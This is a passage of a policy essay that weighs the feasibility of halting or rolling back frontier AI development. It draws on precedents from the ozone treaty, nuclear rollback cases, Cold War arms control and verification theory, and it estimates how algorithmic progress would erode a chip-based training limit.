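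The further back a government goes, the worse an older model is as a substitute. Anthropic's fourteenfold growth in revenue suggests that customers now pay for work that 2024 models could not do. Losing even the newest model would affect some users immediately. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, so a security team that used it for defence could not get the same help from Opus 4.8. Test scores don't reliably predict whether users will accept a substitute. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after its users rejected a replacement that scored better on most tests.

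The ozone treaty allowed hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs, as a stopgap. Manufacturers switched to them in many products while governments prepared to phase them out as well. Developed countries froze HCFCs in 1996 and had to cut them by 35 per cent by 2004, 75 per cent by 2010, 90 per cent by 2015 and completely by 2020. Governments could similarly let people use older AI models while developers look for a safer design.

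HCFCs were a useful substitute because they did the same job as CFCs with less harm. An older AI model is a safer substitute only if it lacks the dangerous ability. When Anthropic gave the flaw from the Amazon report to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese competitor, Kimi K2.7, all eight could write the same demonstration as Fable 5 of how to exploit it. Anthropic had an interest in that result because it wanted its product back on the market. But if the result is right, the government took Fable 5 away from all its users for 18 days while the ability that had alarmed officials remained available in other models.

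## What does nuclear rollback show?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many more have tried to get them and stopped. Specialists call this rollback. In *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, Eisenstadt (2023) applies the term both to countries that disarm and to those that abandon an attempt to build a bomb. He reserves "reversal" for countries that halt part of their effort but keep the option of building one.

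Few countries that renounced nuclear weapons also gave up the underlying technology by closing their reactors and the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Most kept a civilian nuclear industry, and some kept plants that could make bomb material. The rollback objection to an AI moratorium assumes that governments would have to remove chips and models in ordinary use, which is closer to closing reactors than to dismantling bombs.

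### How often countries have stopped, and why

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more countries might get nuclear weapons within a decade. That year the US Defense Department forecast only eight (Knox and Squassoni 2021). *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) counts 32 countries that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Ten of them built a bomb, 17 had a weapons programme but never built one, and five had only civilian programmes. So 63 per cent of the countries with weapons programmes never built a bomb. Not all of them stopped by choice, since it took two wars and years of weapons inspections to end Iraq's programme.

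Levite's 2002 article *Never Say Never Again* attributed nuclear restraint mainly to the United States, which had created a political climate that encouraged governments to give up or limit their nuclear programmes. He thought some of these governments might still change their minds. Levite (2019) cautioned that research on these cases depends on good primary evidence, much of which governments keep secret.

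Rupal Mehta compared the rewards and punishments that countries have used to get others to give up their nuclear weapons programs. According to a review of her book *Delaying Doomsday* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, governments were most likely to stop when they faced sanctions and a threat of force but could also accept an offer that let their leaders save face. The reviewer found this persuasive but saw some weaknesses. Mehta's data record sanctions only as present or absent, though freezing a few officials' assets is very different from cutting off a whole industry. The threat of attack may also be one reason a government wants a bomb.

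Eisenstadt says that changes of government, economic trouble and doubts about whether the weapons were useful also helped countries give up nuclear weapons programmes. It also helped if leaders had never publicly committed to a bomb, because they could then drop the programme without embarrassment. AI companies would find it harder to stop without embarrassment, because they have raised money by promising investors better models.

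### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, check their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and countries that already have the technology are supposed to help them. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

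The bargain gives governments a reason to accept inspectors, but also lets them acquire much of what they would need for a bomb. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons. A member can legally build such a plant and then leave the treaty at three months' notice. Whitlark and Mehta found that rivalries, alliances and economic strength are better explanations than energy needs for which countries acquired this technology. India, which did not join the treaty, also showed the danger of civilian help. The United States was its main supplier of nuclear technology from 1955 to 1965, and India exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

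The NPT was weak at first. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an essay on lessons for AI, likens the early treaty to a white picket fence because it lacked effective verification and many important countries stayed out. China, France and South Africa joined only in the early 1990s. Governments had two decades to fill these gaps because building a bomb was slow and expensive. They would have much less time with AI if a country outside an AI treaty had enough chips for a frontier training run, which takes only months.

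Miotti's draft AI treaty borrows from the NPT. Its members would promise to share the benefits of safe AI and to negotiate an end to any AI arms race. The MIRI draft's offer is more attractive than the NPT's in one respect, because countries would keep models and chips they already use. Many NPT members were promised help with power stations they never built.

### How inspectors account for uranium

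IAEA inspectors check nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They compare what a plant should contain with what they find there:

missing material = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments − closing stock.

IAEA inspectors weigh containers, take samples to measure how enriched the uranium is, and leave seals and cameras so they don't have to remeasure everything on the next visit. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026).

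Even this bookkeeping is inexact. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on cameras and seals as well as scales.

### South Africa and the former Soviet republics

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and given them up, as Scheinman (2021) notes. It had six finished devices. As apartheid and the Cold War were ending, its government decided the weapons no longer served a purpose, took them apart, melted down the uranium and joined the NPT in 1991. It did not tell the world about the bombs until 1993.

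The IAEA therefore had to verify the disarmament after it had happened. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it had produced, and found the amount consistent with South Africa's declaration. South Africa kept its nuclear power station, its research reactor and the uranium from the bombs, which remained under IAEA inspection. It received no large payment, though disarming helped end its isolation, and it has kept to the decision for 35 years.

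Ukraine inherited roughly 1,900 strategic warheads, made for long-range missiles and bombers, when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It sent the last of them to Russia by June 1996. American inspectors checked the destruction of missiles and silos, and Ukrainian observers could follow the dismantling of warheads in Russia. In return, Ukraine received fuel for its power reactors, American money for the dismantling, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders.

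Ukraine has not tried to rebuild the arsenal, but Russia broke its assurance by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) warns that the war may give other vulnerable countries a reason to seek nuclear weapons. But keeping the warheads might not have protected Ukraine. Eisenstadt points out that Russia retained operational control of them and that Ukraine probably could not have maintained them.

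Kazakhstan gave up about 1,400 warheads by 1995, on similar terms, and has not sought nuclear weapons since. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it out of the country. Belarus returned its last missiles in 1996, under a timetable that Russia had forced it to sign in 1992, according to the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic project on emerging powers. Belarus has not tried to build its own nuclear weapons, but in 2022 it dropped its non-nuclear status from its constitution, and President Lukashenko asked Russia to station tactical nuclear weapons there. Russia announced in 2023 that it would.

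### Countries that stopped before they had a bomb

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. It had bought bomb designs and centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Much of the equipment was still in crates. American and British teams removed it while the IAEA checked the inventory. Libya kept a research reactor but converted it to less enriched fuel. In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions.

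Libya never restarted its nuclear weapons programme. But in 2011 Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, which may have taught other governments that disarming is risky. The bomb designs were harder to remove than the centrifuges. Investigators later found electronic copies of weapon designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the smuggling network that had supplied Libya.

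Argentina and Brazil were rivals who gave up their programmes together. In 1991, after both had moved from military to civilian rule, they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check each country's nuclear material alongside the IAEA. This let each country see that the other had stopped. Both kept their reactors and the right to enrich uranium, and the arrangement has lasted. It is an encouraging precedent for mutual inspection by the United States and China, though neither Argentina nor Brazil had built a bomb or depended on one for its defence.

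### Iran and the origin of breakout time

Specialists have long asked how quickly a country could build a bomb if it decided to, which the chapter *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* calls the "nuclear latency" question. Breakout time, a narrower measure, is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb at its declared plants. Turning the uranium into a usable weapon takes longer.

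The 2015 agreement with Iran was built around this measure. It cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and Iran's basic centrifuge did about 0.9 units a year. The permitted machines would therefore have needed

5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years.

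All 19,000 of Iran's centrifuges together could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about three and a half months. They would have needed less time if they had started with uranium that Iran had already enriched for reactors, since enriching it to that level takes about 70 per cent of the work. The US government put the breakout time before the 2015 nuclear deal at two to three months, and Eisenstadt puts it at one to two. To lengthen it to about a year, Iran had to remove centrifuges and also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from over 7,000 kilograms to 300.

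Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran kept its power station, some enrichment and its scientists. It put its surplus centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring and received relief from sanctions. Although the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Even if both countries had complied, the main limits on enrichment would have ended by 2031.

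By 2023 Iran was running more than 7,000 centrifuges, about 15 per cent more than the deal allowed, but Eisenstadt estimates that its breakout time was then no more than a week or two. The new centrifuges were faster, and Iran had uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further work to reach weapons grade. A limit on the number of AI chips could fail in a similar way if developers had faster chips, better algorithms and a more capable model to start from.

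Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then shut inspectors out of them. European governments restored UN sanctions that September, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Fighting eased in April, but talks on new nuclear limits never began, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

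In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station that month. As of its 13 November report, the IAEA still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. The agency also no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has, or exactly where it was building a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el regreso de inspectores* (2026).

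Before the 2025 war, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily. After seventeen months without access, their records were unreliable, and a register of AI chips would become unreliable in the same way if inspectors lost access. A government might also be reluctant to provide such a register, because a precise list of data centres would help a rival choose targets. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings on Iran, and that Iran accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' authority as cover.

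### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme, in exchange for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. IAEA inspectors watched the frozen plant at Yongbyon for eight years. But the freeze left about 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage there, containing enough plutonium for several bombs.

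The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The promised reactors were still unfinished. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT, extracted the plutonium and tested a bomb in 2006. It partly disabled the plant under another deal in 2007, then expelled the inspectors again in 2009.

The 1994 freeze delayed North Korea's plutonium bombs by several years, but it left the plant, the fuel rods and the scientists in place, so the program could restart quickly. A freeze on AI training that left every chip in place would carry the same risk. But a government may agree to stop more readily if it keeps the means to start again, so demanding that it give up everything could prevent an agreement.

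### Are chips like centrifuges?

Like centrifuges, chips are specialised machines that become dangerous only in large numbers. Inspectors can count both, estimate their combined capacity and watch them in storage. Export controls can restrict both, and chips are probably easier to control at the source, since a single company makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Inspectors can find evidence of what centrifuges have done by measuring how enriched a plant's uranium is and by testing dust for traces of forbidden enrichment. Chips leave no comparable residue to test.

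Iran also had far fewer machines, and its people did not depend on them. It removed about 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, without causing power cuts, because its only nuclear power station ran on Russian fuel. Removing two-thirds of the world's AI chips would mean disconnecting more than 13 million H100-equivalents, even by the end-2025 count, and many of those serve customers every day. The nuclear cases therefore give little support to the idea that governments could remove AI hardware without intolerable disruption, but much more to a halt that leaves most of it in use under inspection.

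### Knowledge, weights and material

Rollback has never required governments to erase what scientists know. *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, Pilat's report on a 2014 workshop, includes expertise and tacit knowledge (skills learned by practice) in a country's ability to build a bomb. South Africa's engineers still knew how to build one after the rollback. A political decision kept the rollback in place, backed by inspection of the plants and uranium that the engineers would have needed. This weakens the claim that an AI halt is hopeless because too many people know the methods.

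Model weights are harder to control than nuclear material. A bomb design is useless to someone who can't get enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas a couple of servers are enough to run a strong open model. The IAEA's accounting wouldn't work on weights either. Stealing 25 kilograms of uranium leaves the stock 25 kilograms short, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors could seal the machines that store a closed model, but they couldn't use an inventory to prove that no other copy exists.

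An existing AI model can also help to build its successor. Uranium already enriched to 60 per cent brings a country closer to a bomb, but it doesn't help engineers design better centrifuges. The NPT therefore offers no precedent for restricting the use of existing models in AI research.

### None of them was a leading power

None of the five original nuclear powers has disarmed. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals by treaty, but each kept thousands of warheads. Most members of the NPT renounced weapons they did not have, while the treaty allowed the five to keep theirs. A moratorium on frontier AI would have to begin with the two countries furthest ahead.

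That makes Mehta's combination of rewards and threats hard to apply. The United States could press South Korea and Taiwan to stop because both relied on its protection. No country has that kind of power over the United States or China. Each could offer to stop if the other stopped too, as Argentina and Brazil did, but both would be giving up a technology they expect to bring great wealth and military strength.

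If the United States and China did agree to a moratorium, the nuclear record would be a more useful guide to getting other countries to join. The two could offer access to chips and existing models, and threaten to cut off countries that refused. Other governments would still have reason to doubt the offer, because Russia invaded Ukraine after promising to respect its borders, and the United States left the Iran deal while Iran was complying.

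## What does arms control show about stopping a technology and removing what is deployed?

The United States and the Soviet Union never gave up their nuclear weapons, but they negotiated limits on them for decades. Those agreements are a closer precedent for a moratorium between the United States and China than other countries' disarmament, because neither superpower could force the other to sign. Some agreements stopped the development of new weapons but left existing ones in place, while others required governments to destroy weapons already in service.

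### Halts that left the arsenals in place

In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. Each had separately promised to stop, but they had not signed a treaty. No inspectors checked, so each government relied on its own seismographs and on aircraft that sampled the air for fallout. The moratorium lasted almost three years. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb within days and more than 50 that autumn, including the largest in history.

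The Soviet Union could move so fast because its scientists had prepared the tests while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but it was not ready for a new series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. No one had promised to stop making bombs either, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. Companies could likewise resume AI training quickly after a halt if they had kept buying chips, improving algorithms and storing data for the next run.

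Talks on a full ban then stalled over inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also a chance to spy. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance.

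That treaty is still in force, but it did little to slow weapons development. The three countries moved their tests underground, and the United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. An AI agreement that banned only the largest training runs, because inspectors can detect those, might likewise push developers towards smaller runs and post-training.

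SALT I, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. The United States could keep about 1,050 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate ceilings for submarines. Each side checked compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Both countries kept to the limits informally after the five years ended, until the United States abandoned them in 1986.

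SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, which weakened it. Between 1970 and 1975 the United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, so the same number of silos held 1,650 warheads. Algorithmic progress would similarly weaken a limit on chips or training runs.

### Agreements that removed weapons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and kept a permanent post outside a missile plant in each country. Because the ban covered the whole class, any missile found after the deadline was a violation, and inspectors didn't have to check quotas.

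Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The treaty also let each country remove and keep a missile's nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying the rest, which for AI would be like scrapping the chips and keeping the model weights.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession as well as use. Eight members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and international inspectors verified their destruction. The work was expensive and slow. The original deadline was 2007, but the United States did not destroy its last munition until July 2023.

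The Chemical Weapons Convention let the chemical industry keep operating. It lists chemicals by risk, and factories that handle them have to declare them and admit inspectors. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but none has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The system has failed at times. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators found that its forces used sarin and chlorine afterwards. Nobody could have removed all the chlorine, because cities need it to purify water. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still counts the convention, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, among the strongest precedents for a binding AI regime.

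The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, partly under the cover of civilian research, into a programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over trade secrets, biodefence and export controls, and partly to the technology, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

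| Agreement | What happened to existing weapons | Verification | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Stayed, and production continued | National seismographs and air sampling | Almost three years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Stayed, and production continued | Detection from a distance | Still in force |
| SALT I, 1972 | Stayed, under a ceiling on launchers | Satellites | Five years, then informally until 1986 |
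| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both countries destroyed 2,692 missiles | Inspectors until 2001, then national intelligence | 31 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Members destroyed 72,304 tonnes of declared agents | Inspectors at destruction sites and factories | Still in force, with violations |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Members had to destroy any stocks | None | Still in force, though the Soviet Union broke it from the start |

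Governments have removed deployed weapons on a large scale, but no civilian depended on those weapons. When ordinary industry used the same materials as a weapon, as with chemical weapons, governments destroyed the weapon and inspected the industry. Rolling back AI would require removing the AI industry's own equipment and products.

### What is left of US–Russian limits in 2026

No treaty now limits the size of the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The last one, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

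New START had extensive verification. The United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of weapons and inspected each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's caps on weapons. President Putin later offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did too. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refuses to limit its growing arsenal.

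The podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia and the United States were holding no talks on a replacement. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but such a statement sets no limits, even if the account is accurate.

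*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from arms control, argues that an agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. The historical record does not fully support this. Both sides kept to SALT I after it expired, even though it had no inspectors, while New START lapsed because the two governments no longer wanted the same thing. Daley points out that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

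### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Governments let inspectors into missile plants and chemical factories but not into biological laboratories. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe attribute such differences to two properties of the technology.

The political scientists call one property distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on how much the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development, and deployment, and on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. If the uses are hard to tell apart, a brief inspection reveals too little, so inspectors need closer access.

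The other property is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more likely an inspection is to reveal too much. Uranium enrichment has few uses and happens at isolated sites, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector in a drone factory might learn about many weapons and products that the agreement doesn't cover.

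| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Governments rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors, as with ships and aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Governments need close inspection and can tolerate it, as with nuclear technology | "Dead zone": inspectors need access that governments won't give, as with cyber weapons |

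Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. By their own rating, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one (modern biological weapons) supports it moderately, and five are neutral.

The most persuasive cases are those where the technology changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union launched satellites and warheads with the same boosters from the same sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known surface pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on SALT I.

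Space weapons became harder to restrict as satellites came into wider use. In 1967, when satellites were few and specialised, the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit and included no inspection system. The United States and the Soviet Union later tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, but three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. By then, satellites also served ordinary military units and many businesses, and US officials feared what inspections would expose.

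The evidence is limited because Vaynman and Volpe rated both the technologies and how well each case fitted their theory, and because other things changed along with the technology. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles and satellites took better pictures, although Vaynman and Volpe argue that neither explains why the line between missiles and space rockets became clearer. More importantly for AI, they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as well as components such as microprocessors. Their conclusions about AI therefore extend the theory beyond the cases they tested.

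Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look like civilian AI unless inspectors can see how it works, and they expect governments to refuse that access because the same algorithms will be in use throughout their armed forces and economies. In a later chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they reject an "IAEA for AI" and suggest a "cartel" of leading countries and companies that would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware. They doubt that one country could impose such rules, because AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need specialised factories. That claim is hard to reconcile with how few companies can make advanced chips.

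### Training runs, chips and models

Vaynman and Volpe ask whether inspectors could tell military AI from civilian AI. A moratorium would limit militaries and companies alike, so its inspectors would instead have to tell forbidden activity from permitted activity. How hard that is depends on whether they are inspecting training runs, chips or finished models.

A frontier training run is fairly easy to recognise, since it can occupy 100,000 chips for months. The biggest difficulty is the speed of conversion, because an operator can switch chips from serving customers to training without changing the hardware. Few organisations carry out such runs, so inspectors would need access to only those few. They might see a company's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets, but would learn much less about how the rest of the country uses AI. Large runs are close to nuclear technology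 both in how easily they can be recognised and in how few organisations would need inspecting, and governments accepted close inspection of a few nuclear sites.

Smaller training runs are harder to recognise, especially reinforcement learning, which looks much like inference. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank transfers to stay below a reporting threshold. Enforcing a lower limit therefore means looking for less distinctive activity in more places.

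AI chips are also easy to recognise, but they have many uses, which makes them more like aircraft. A 1990 treaty limited combat aircraft and armoured vehicles in Europe, and inspectors counted them under restrictions on when and where they could go. Governments could count chips in a similar way, although a count at a military data centre would reveal something about its capacity. Checking what the chips are doing would be more intrusive, because the work may belong to a bank, a hospital or an intelligence agency. For this reason, Daley puts frontier computing between missiles in silos and biotechnology.

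Inference-only chips would help by making the permitted use physically different from the forbidden one. The superpowers unintentionally did something similar for rockets when they put missiles in silos to protect them from attack. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hickey concluded from the INF Treaty that making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart would be crucial to verifying future agreements.

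Deployed models belong in the dead zone because the same weights can draft a contract or help design the next model, and because businesses, laboratories and armed forces all use the same few products. Inspectors would have to read people's requests to learn what a model was doing, and search private computers to confirm that nobody had a banned one.

The theory is therefore much less discouraging for a freeze than for a rollback. A freeze depends mainly on finding large training runs and counting chips, while a rollback of models would require inspections where governments are least likely to allow them. The difference shrinks if a freeze also has to stop people from using existing models for AI research, as it probably would with 2026 models.

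### Is AI harder to limit than nuclear arms?

An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with earlier arms control on eight points and finds AI the least favourable case for control on all of them. For example, inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material, but the same AI models serve civilians and soldiers. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology, where countries compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent.

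These are good arguments against an agreement to limit only military AI, but they are weaker against a halt to training, which doesn't depend on separating civilian models from military ones. Inspectors can also count two of the inputs on NIPP's list, computing power and chip factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Baker's view that, with some preparation, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than the verification already achieved in nuclear arms control.

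A halt to training resembles a test ban more than disarmament, since it would stop an activity and leave existing systems in place. A ban on possession, such as the one Miotti proposes, is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which his draft draws on for some principles.

Even so, a training halt would be harder to police than a test ban, because other countries can detect most nuclear explosions from far away but not training runs. A single violation would also matter more. After a forbidden test shows that a design works, the country still has to build the weapons, whereas a forbidden training run produces a finished model that its owner can copy at once. Daley warns that if inspectors discover a run only after the model is finished, governments will know about the violation but will have had no warning of it.

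Daley also doubts that better monitoring would necessarily bring an agreement closer. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves doubts about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. AI could make this worse, because an analyst with good software might work out a company's research schedule from harmless-looking records of chip use. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. The method could work, but they assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat. Opponents of a training limit could make similar assumptions about every hidden data centre they can imagine.

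Joint testing might settle some of these disputes in advance. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially before governments take fixed positions.

The bigger obstacle is that the leading country may not want to stop. NIPP thinks China is behind in AI models and hardware, so China would gain by slowing everyone else while it caught up. Daley accepts that a government expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have no reason to agree even to monitoring. By the time of SALT I, the superpowers were roughly equal and each could destroy the other. The United States and China have no such balance in AI. If their leaders came to believe that superintelligence would endanger both countries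 no matter who built it, they would be closer to the position of Kennedy and Khrushchev, who agreed to the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

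## How long could a halt last if existing chips and models stayed?

A limit on AI training would weaken every year even if everyone obeyed it, because algorithms keep improving. If existing chips and models stayed in use, factories might also keep making more chips, and researchers could use the models to look for better methods. By contrast, the Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted more than 60 years without anyone having to tighten it.

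### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared language models from about a decade by how well they predicted text. The highest figures, from 16 to 60, are claims about how much less computation a later developer needs to match an existing model. A later developer can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

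Both kinds of progress could occur during a halt that left today's models in use. A secret developer could learn from those models until it matched them, perhaps at roughly the higher rate. After that it would have no better model to copy, so the threefold rate is a better guide to how fast anyone could move past today's frontier.

Even that rate might not continue. It comes from years when companies kept increasing their research budgets, and a halt would end many of the large experiments in which researchers test their ideas. But existing models could also speed up research. If they doubled its speed, each year would bring two years' progress, and the yearly gain would rise from threefold to ninefold.

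### What 16 chips could do

The MIRI draft treaty would let anyone run 16 H100s without monitoring. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, they perform

16 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

in a year, a hundredth of what GPT-4 is estimated to have taken. After four years of threefold progress, methods would be 3⁴ = 81 times as efficient. A year's work on the same chips would then be worth about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by today's methods, close to GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵.

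If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, a training run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP would be equivalent to one of 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after four years, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 took. If efficiency rose sixteenfold every year, the same run would be equivalent to 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 26 times Grok 4's total. The second figure means little, though, because catch-up gains stop once the follower has caught up.

More generally, suppose a model takes F operations to train by today's methods, the owner of some chips can perform C operations in a year, and efficiency improves r-fold each year. The model comes within the owner's reach after

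T = log(F ÷ C) ÷ log r

years, plus a year for the training run. For 16 H100s, this gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until GPT-4 is in reach | Years until Grok 4 is in reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 19.3 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 11.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to the chips' owner. They assume that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and run at half their peak speed in practice, and calculate that 16 H100s would then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Using these assumptions brings the dates in the threefold row forward by about ten months.

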